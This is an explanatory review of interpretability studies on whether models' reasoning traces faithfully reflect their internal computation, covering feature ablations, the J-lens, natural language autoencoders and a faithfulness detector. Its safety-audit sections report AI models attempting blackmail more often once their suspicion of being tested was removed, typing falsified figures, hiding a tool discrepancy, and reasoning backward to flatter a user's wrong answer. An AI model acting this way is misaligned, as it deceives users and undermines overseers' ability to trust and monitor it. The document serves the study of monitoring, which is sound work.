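However, the test finds features that respond when a model reads "B", which are not necessarily the ones that make it write "B". *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that distinguishes these input features from output features and found that steering works best with output features. Sparing a handful of features from ablation also proves little when ablating the several dozen others is enough to destroy the answer. A better test would reorder the options so that the same content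 appears under a different letter, then check whether the important features follow the content or the letter.

In another appendix, the team tested whether the shared features are generic. They marked every feature that was shared in over 90% of a dataset's questions and removed only the other shared features. They report that 87% of the effect remained on average, though the figures in their table average about 82%, and the share falls to 30% for Llama on LogiQA.

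The same table also reports the reverse ablation, which removes only the generic features. In Gemma-2-9B, this produced a drop of 0.83 on ARC-Easy and 0.39 on LogiQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.41 for the full shared set. About two dozen features that are active for nearly every question were therefore enough to produce almost the whole drop in that model, and such features can hardly be reasons for a particular answer. Removing the generic features had much less effect in the Qwen3 models (0.19 out of 0.97 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy), so the objection applies less to them.

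In the last check, the team instead wiped the hidden state and put back only the shared features, which fully restored the answer's original probability. Random sets of the same size restored 45% on average, but over 90% in Llama, where most active features are shared. So the shared features are sufficient for the answer, at least in the Qwen3 models. However, a set of features that encoded only "answer B" would also pass this test.

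Δ*p* also agrees poorly with other measures of faithfulness. For Llama on LogiQA, its rank correlation with text-based tests such as truncation was about 0.10. Its correlation with a score that compares a trace with the model's internal circuits was 0.30, but that score rises as a trace becomes less faithful. Unless the team reversed the score's sign, the two measures tend to disagree about which traces are more faithful.

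### Important features that the trace doesn't mention

Wang and colleagues conclude that causally important concepts are not always in the trace. Their main example is a LogiQA question about the crisis facing Beijing's folk art as the city modernises. Gemma-2-9B chose B, "Folk culture needs rescue protection", in both runs. In its trace, the model repeated that folk art faces an unprecedented crisis and rejected the other options as unsupported by the text.

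Another language model described the shared features. In the early layers, they concerned Chinese names and places. A feature in layer 21 responded to exam-style text of the kind found in translations from Chinese, though there is no mention of translation in the trace. A feature in layer 32 responded to judgements about whether a statement is correct. Removing the shared features caused drops of 0.67 at layer 5, 0.36 at layer 21 and 0.66 at layer 32.

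The translation feature isn't yet a hidden concept in the sense used here. Each Δ*p* measures the effect of removing the whole shared set of features at a layer, which averaged 57 for this model and dataset. The team chose by hand a few whose descriptions fitted the topic. Nobody removed the translation feature alone, so its own effect is unknown. Even if it had one, a reader would hardly expect an explanation of the answer to mention that the passage sounds translated. A hidden concept would be something like the supervisor's preference, which a reader would want to know about but the trace leaves out.

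One example of a low Δ*p* comes from a question about what a student should measure to find out which soil suits a plant best. Gemma-2-2B wrote that the height of the plants is not related to the type of soil, dismissed the other three options in the same words, and then chose height, which is correct. Δ*p* was 0.18, compared with an average of 0.48 for that model on ARC-Easy. The trace doesn't support the answer. But the paper gives only three such cases, which are too few to show that a low Δ*p* generally identifies traces that don't support their answers.

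### Adding features instead of removing them

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, added features instead of removing them. They moved features from a run with chain-of-thought prompting into a run without it, to see whether the correct answer became more likely. They used GSM8K problems and two old models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B.

The chain-of-thought prompt consisted of three worked examples followed by the problem, and the plain prompt was the problem alone. The team took the hidden state in layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The features they moved therefore reflect the model having just read worked solutions, not reasoning of its own.

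In the larger model, moving two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 with one autoencoder and 3.2 with another. A rise of 3.2 makes the answer about 25 times as likely, but it can still be very unlikely if its original probability was very small. Moving more features didn't help further. In the smaller model, the patches had no reliable benefit and often did harm.

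Chen and colleagues ranked features by how much they differed between the two runs. Surprisingly, randomly chosen features, used as a control, often worked better than the top-ranked ones. The team takes this to mean that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

The result could have less interesting explanations. The team trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, activations from two separate dictionaries aren't directly comparable. Feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in the other, so swapping them could insert something arbitrary. Also, according to the methods section, the random features were drawn from the whole dictionary, where nearly all activations are zero, so most of these swaps would replace zero with zero and should do nothing. If they helped more than swapping the features that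 differed most, some of the gain presumably came from passing the hidden state through the autoencoder. To test this, the experiment would need a run that encodes and decodes the state without swapping any features.

### When an ablation breaks the format

Cheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and picked the three features with the highest total activation on a set of competition problems. They then scaled those features down by 10% to 100% throughout the model's reasoning trace.

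One of the three, number 4416, looked like a reasoning feature. It was most active on intermediate calculations and on phrases such as "Wait, let's see". The table shows what happened when the team suppressed each feature. The middle columns give changes per 1,000 tokens. LaTeX is the notation these models use for formulas.

| Feature | Phrases such as "wait" and "perhaps" | LaTeX expressions | Boxed answers retained | Length of output |
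|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | −40.3 | 0% | +454% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | −35.2 | 10% | +410% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | −29.5 | 0% | +107% |

Mathematical notation declined in all three cases, and the boxed final answer almost vanished. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the same features support both reasoning and formatting, so that neither can be removed cleanly without the other.

The damage may have a simpler source, because the outputs became two to five times as long and much more repetitive. A model stuck repeating "wait" never boxes an answer, and the repetition also reduces the share of formulas in its output. The team chose the most active features, and removing the largest components of a hidden state might disrupt a model whatever they represent. Suppressing other features of similar strength would show whether the effect is specific to these three.

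A wrong answer after ablating a feature may mean only that the model lost the ability to finish, as with the attention heads that Dura and colleagues zeroed. If the output's length, repetition and format stay the same, a wrong answer is much better evidence that the model lost a reason it had relied on.

### "Reasoning features" that respond to a few words

The label on feature 4416 may be wrong, because a feature that is active on "Wait, let's see" could track the word "wait" rather than reconsideration. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested many features for this problem in six models, covering 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

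Like other researchers, they first ran a model on reasoning traces and on ordinary web text and selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text, which contained no reasoning. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data.

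Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to the inserted words. This range includes effects as small as *d* = 0.2, and the team tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest. In the combinations that the main text reports, 23% to 66% of candidates showed large effects (*d* of at least 0.8), which is still a lot for features meant to represent reasoning.

The team then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for evidence against the 248 features that had not responded. For each feature, the model generated a hypothesis about what it detected, non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning traces that kept their meaning but should no longer activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

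That is a demanding standard, and a test that every candidate fails would be more convincing if a feature known to be sound passed it. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since reasoning might be spread over many.

#### Why the method favours simple cues

They offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the hidden states behind reasoning have two parts: a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a variable part of total strength *b* spread evenly over *n* other directions. An autoencoder that penalises activation reduces each activation by a fixed amount, λ/2, and sets anything smaller to zero. The expected share of the variable part's energy (its squared length) that survives is at most

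√(2/π) × e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*n* / (2*b*)

Suppose a cue and a variable part both have strength 1, but the variable part is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty removes 0.3 from every activation, the cue survives at 0.7. For the variable part, *u* is 3, and less than 0.3% of its energy survives. The autoencoder's features therefore capture almost nothing except the cue, even though the two parts were equally strong.

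This model is idealised, but it implies that ablation can mislead. Information the autoencoder drops remains in the error term, which subtracting features leaves unchanged. A researcher could remove the "wait" feature, see no change in the answer, and conclude that reconsidering had no role, even though most of the relevant information was still there.

Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the candidate features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. They describe the changes across their benchmarks as minimal or negative, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions, which again looks more like broken output than altered reasoning.

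These objections apply mainly to features that researchers have named after a process, such as reasoning or reflection, because the features respond to words that accompany it. They apply less to features for ordinary content. A "spider" feature should respond to the word "spider", and a feature for the supervisor's preference should respond to a sentence about that preference.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

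In an earlier study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs to trace content of this kind through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of each layer with a network of sparse features, related to an autoencoder, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. Each graph maps the routes from one prompt to one output token.

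In one prompt, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude couldn't compute the cosine on its own, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

In the graph, the 0.8 traced back to the user's suggested answer of 4 and to the upcoming multiplication by 5. Claude had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find an intermediate value that would give that answer. The team tested this explanation by suppressing groups of features along the path and checking the effect on what Claude wrote next.

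Here the model worked backward from its answer to the calculation that the trace presents as the answer's source. Cutting the trace might well have changed the answer anyway, since accepting the 0.8 leads to 4. Researchers needed the internal features to see that the model had reasoned backward.

It is only one example, on a prompt the researchers designed, and they reported that their graphs satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But it avoids the main weakness of the shared-feature experiments because it links specific features with identifiable content to a specific step in the text.

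## Editing the unspoken concepts a model is ready to put into words

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had to build a new attribution graph for each prompt and work out what its features meant. A later method from Anthropic, the J-lens, needs to be prepared only once per model, and every direction it finds is already labeled with a word. A researcher can look for "spider" in a hidden state, swap it for "ant" or remove it without first training a sparse autoencoder.

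### How the J-lens finds a direction for each word

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to know which words a model would become more likely to write, immediately or later, if one of its hidden states changed slightly. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a passage and take the hidden state at one layer and position. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would alter each number in the final-layer hidden states, at that position and every later one. This grid of sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
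2. Average the grids over the positions in 1,000 ordinary passages of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix, *J*, for each layer.
3. Multiply *J* by *W*, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into scores for the next token. Each row of *WJ* is the direction for one token.

To read a hidden state *h*, the researcher computes

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

and sorts the tokens by score. Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output.

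Averaging over the 1,000 passages separates a concept's effect on whether the model writes the word from its effects in particular contexts. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" also makes "8" more likely. Few of the passages involve counting legs, so the average effect is mostly a greater tendency to write "spider".

The logit lens, which Li and colleagues used to compare hidden states with written steps, leaves out *J* and so treats every layer as if it encoded words the way the last layer does. The logit lens and the J-lens agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens finds unstated concepts in earlier layers. It did better than the logit lens even when the team averaged over only ten passages.

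In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers they are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly show the next token. In the informative range, about 25 token directions are typically active at once. The J-space is the set of states that can be formed by combining a few such directions. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's hidden states.

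### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (5, 1, 3). If the "spider" direction is (1, 0, 0) and the "ant" direction is (0, 1, 0), the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant". Swapping the two amounts gives (1, 5, 3). The third number, which might encode that the question is about legs, stays the same. Later layers then retrieve the number of legs an ant has, and the answer changes from 8 to 6.

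Real token directions overlap, so the general formula is

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), with *c* = *V*⁺*h*

The columns of *V* are the two directions, and multiplying the state by *V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, gives the amount of each direction in the state. The function σ swaps the two amounts. The team made this swap at every token position and across a band of layers.

They tried this on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

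Two results count against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction happened to contain a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer itself. A single swap can also change several answers, and it's hard to see how one direction could contain them all. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan.

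Many swaps still fail. Of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. They worked best when the original word's direction was already strongly active. A swap may therefore fail because the model represents the concept in some other way, not because the concept is irrelevant.

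### Testing the J-space part of a concept against the rest

These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, because a direction outside it might represent "spider" just as well. To compare directions inside and outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues first located each concept without the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They approximated the result with 25 token directions, which captured about 10–15% of its variance, and treated the remainder as the part outside the J-space. They then swapped concepts in 90 prompts using each part separately.

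| What the team swapped | Share of answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the larger part works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the J-space at its original values also keeps the old concept there, which counteracts the swap, so the test shows that the J-space part usually determines the answer when the two conflict. Setting the J-space to a neutral value would better test whether the larger part can change the answer by itself.

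The J-space also has a built-in advantage. The J-lens picks directions for their effect on the model's output, so it's unsurprising that they affect which words the model writes. The 61% is still informative, because it's less obvious that these directions should change an answer that depends on a word the model never writes.

### A calculation with no written steps

Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 without writing out any steps. The intermediate results appeared in the J-lens in the order the calculation needs them. The number 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 came in the last few layers. The team also changed each value using a method that doesn't rely on the J-lens, and each change was effective at about the depth where the J-lens had shown that value.

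They tested the order more directly in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 much more likely, since the model only had to add 7. Replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133, because the model still had to double it and then add 7. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. Swapping the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

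These models did serial calculations internally, in a single pass through their layers, whereas the smaller models in Kudo and colleagues' study worked out such calculations one written step at a time. This raises the question of what happens to the internal steps when a model does write them down.

### Removing the ten strongest concepts, with and without a trace

To suppress the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the hidden state's components along the ten most active token directions at each position. They kept the directions for any of the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect internal reasoning more than the choice of the next word. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

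Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on the prompts with an unstated intermediate concept, but changed predictions on ordinary text much less. In a set of fourteen tasks, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its ability to answer MMLU questions, classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage. It performed well below the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation, trivia questions without options and sonnet writing.

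The most important result for reasoning traces is that the ablation hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on GSM8K word problems far less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The team plots the scores as bars relative to the intact model and describes the traced version only as "substantially more robust", so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. Once it has written "21", later positions can read that number from the text, and only one operation remains. The model can still do many one-step tasks under heavy ablation, so it should also be able to solve a long problem broken into such steps. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' point that the trace serves as a model's working memory.

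The experiment has the same four conditions as the invented exam tables earlier: trace or no trace, with internal concepts intact or ablated. The ablation lowers accuracy a lot without a trace and less with one, as in the invented case where either route was enough to produce the answer. The resemblance is only partial, because the ablation removes whatever concepts are active instead of one known concept, and the score measures whether the answer is correct, not why the model gave it.

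The result could also arise because the ablation spares likely next tokens, which probably weakens its effect on traced runs. Just before the model writes "42", that number is usually among its ten most likely tokens, so the ablation doesn't remove it. In a direct answer, 42 is a hidden step that the model isn't about to write, so the ablation can remove it. The model may therefore still need an internal 42 to write "42", and the experiment would not reveal this.

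Traced runs also give Sonnet more chances to correct errors. If the ablation occasionally caused an error in a written step, Sonnet might correct it a sentence later, just as Gemma-2-9B usually recovered from the errors that Jia and Mu planted on the same problem set. Sonnet would then be robust to the ablation because it can correct its work, even if each step relied on the J-space as much as before.

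Finally, answering directly may be a more fragile skill that almost any damage to the model would impair. The team compared the ablation with removing random directions on the two-step prompts and on ordinary text, but on the fourteen tasks they compared it only with the intact Haiku 4.5. Testing the model on both versions of GSM8K after random damage of equal size would help to rule out this explanation.

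To separate writing from reading, a researcher could fix a set of traces from the intact model and ablate the J-space only while the model reads them and answers. If accuracy held up there but fell when the ablation was active during writing, the model would need the J-space to work out the steps but not to use them afterwards. Until someone runs this experiment, the team's explanation seems the most natural one, but it is still inferred from a difference between two scores.

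If this explanation is right, a model that can hold the steps internally depends less on writing them down, so monitors would learn least from the trace on problems that are easy for the model. Heavy ablation also hardly affected accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where the option letters were probably exempt as likely next tokens. Many of the hint experiments used multiple-choice questions too, so a supervisor's preference for option C might reach the answer without using the J-space.

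### Active concepts with no effect, and effects with no active concept

In the Spanish-to-French test from the first section, the concept was active in every task but affected only some of them, and this pattern held across eight passages. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space did not affect how the model continued the text. When the team inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, the model still answered yes after the swap.

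One reason for caution is that the team made this swap at the tokens of the question, not in the passage. The model could still imitate the passage's Spanish words, which may be enough to explain why the continuation stayed in Spanish, without a special automatic process.

An experiment on line lengths avoids that problem because the swap covered every position. The team gave the model text with line breaks at a regular width. The model continued the text and broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

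The model evidently used the line length while continuing the text, but line length did not appear in the J-lens. A concept's absence from the J-lens is therefore poor evidence that the concept had no influence. This is the more serious problem for monitoring, because a well-practised habit, including a harmful one, could also affect the output without appearing in the J-lens.

The J-lens can also pick up what looks like an unstated objection. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then started its response with the option it normally rejects. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" was prominent in the J-lens, much more so than when they started with the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option they had given it, and it never argued for its usual choice. The team did not remove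 "BUT" to see what would change, so it may have had no effect. Even so, one would expect a rationalisation to look like this from inside, with a fluent written argument alongside a sign of conflict that the text leaves out.

### Unstated judgements in safety audits

In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5's hidden states contained "fake" and "fictional" while it was reading the emails. Words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared as it reached the relevant messages. In other audits, the J-lens showed "manipulation" while a model was typing falsified performance figures, and "injection" while it read fabricated search results. In each case, investigators could see a judgement that the model had not yet written down or never would.

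Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about thirty related tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", to see whether the suspicion of a test affected the model's behaviour. The share of runs in which Sonnet wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

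The ablation was active while the model wrote its trace, so it affected both the hidden suspicion and the written one. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, raises this problem in one of the outside reviews Anthropic published with the paper. He suggests the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing certain words, and that a trace without those words then leads to different behaviour. The effect could therefore be entirely indirect, through the trace. Removing the suspicion only after the trace was fixed would show whether it also has a direct effect.

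Nanda still expects some effect beyond this, because the intact model didn't attempt blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test. He thinks the J-lens is a good source of hypotheses for investigators, but expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. That seems right for the audit examples. The word "manipulation" is a useful reason to look more closely at a transcript, but it could come from the model's judgement about the situation as easily as from an intention to manipulate.

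### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A J-lens reading is a list of single tokens with no grammar. For the exam question, it might show "supervisor", "prefer" and "C", but not that the supervisor prefers C. Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them two months earlier in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

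The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One receives a hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of that state. The other reads only the description and produces an estimate of the hidden state. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states, far more than the J-space does.

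A description can be false even if the reconstruction is accurate. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the method might produce the false claim that the text mentions a particular king. The general theme is more often right than the details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Researchers can also edit these descriptions. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about grabbing a carrot, it ended the last line with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state before that line already mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both descriptions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

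Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to investigate misreported tool results during the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In the example that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the model had an arithmetic question whose correct answer was 491 and a calculator that investigators had set to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the calculator's different result.

The answer, 491, shows that the model bypassed the calculator, which didn't supply that number. The model must have worked it out or otherwise favoured it internally, but a user would naturally assume it came from the tool. Why the model didn't disclose this is less clear from its internal readings. In one such case, the J-lens showed "secret" just after the wrong result arrived. This may not indicate deliberate concealment, because the J-lens had shown "hiding" before the result came back, when there was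 no discrepancy to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to instructions describing tool calls as private, and those instructions could also explain "secret".

The team also gave an automated investigator either J-lens readings or natural language descriptions and scored its answers about six transcripts. It did about equally well with both on four of them, including the calculator case. On a transcript about reward hacking, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens readings and 10 with the descriptions. On one where the model unexpectedly switched to Russian, it scored 6.0 and 9.9. The correct answers came from the study of natural language autoencoders, which gave the descriptions an advantage.

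### A partial replication and the method's limits

Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, from just 25 passages. When Qwen worked in several languages or dealt with spelling errors, the J-lens found hidden concepts that matched the original findings. Swapping a concept also had a weak effect on what Qwen said it was thinking of. The team could not replicate the experiments on rhyme planning and arithmetic, which Nanda thinks could be due to their own mistakes or to Qwen being a less capable model.

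The result for facts that need two steps is more troubling, because swapping the final answer in Qwen was always more effective than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy. "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related inside the model that changing one is nearly the same as changing the other, in which case there was no separate intermediate step to find. Gurnee and colleagues tested and rejected this same trivial explanation for Claude. Their timing results still support a separate step in their models, but a correct answer to such a question isn't enough to show that another model uses one.

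Nanda's group also found, as the original study had not, that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences. Pushing the hidden states away from these tokens' J-lens directions made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, but removing the directions had little effect. The group calls the findings preliminary, but they suggest that removing a J-lens direction may leave much of the concept behind.

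The ablation of the ten strongest directions may have the same weakness. Several active tokens can name a single idea, such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the word "shark". In the same set of reviews, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss the J-space's capacity in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and note that its 25 or so active tokens may amount to only a few coherent ideas. Removing ten tokens might therefore eliminate one idea, or leave enough related tokens to preserve it.

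The J-lens also can't fully show concepts whose names are longer than one token. In the blackmail scenario, it could show only "black", the first part of "blackmail". The team's extended version handles longer words by averaging hidden states from passages in which a given word would come next. Using it to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the ordinary J-lens couldn't do. But researchers have to choose the words in advance, so the extended version can't find concepts they didn't include.

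The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance, but it can have a large effect because later layers amplify its directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. However, swapping the part of a concept outside the J-space still changed 28% of answers.

### Detecting unfaithful traces with the J-lens

If unfaithful traces left a recognisable pattern in the J-space, software could flag them without any swaps or cuts. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector called VERITAS on this idea in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They collected questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, and divided each trace into fifths. For each layer and each fifth, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states of the faithful and unfaithful traces, then used the J-lens to find the words that best matched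 it. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful traces.

For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the hidden states match these words, where the matches occur and how they change as the trace goes on. A simple classifier combines the measurements. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. The early-answering test is based on Lanham and colleagues' truncation method.

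| Method, averaged over five datasets | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Best competing method on average | 0.655 | 0.644 |
| Early answering | 0.607 | 0.564 |

VERITAS's advantage is smaller than these averages suggest, because different competitors did best on different datasets. With Qwen, it beat the strongest competitor on each dataset by 1 to 9 points. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it kept 88–90% of its accuracy. If its accuracy on the original dataset were 0.72, it would fall to about 0.64, and its margin over guessing would shrink by more than a third.

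The larger problem is that the detector often uses hidden states from a model that didn't write the trace. Many of the traces came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team gave each finished trace to Qwen or Llama and recorded that model's hidden states as it processed the text. Those states show how Qwen or Llama represents the question and the written reasoning, so they can't show the computation that led GPT-4o-mini to its answer.

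VERITAS is therefore closer to an automated judge of the text than to a direct view of hidden reasoning. Some of the labels also describe something visible in the text. In one dataset, every trace followed a misleading hint, and a trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint. A reader could check that without hidden states, although the small language models that served as judges did it badly. To detect a supervisor's preference that a trace never mentions, the detector would need hidden states recorded from the model as it wrote the trace.
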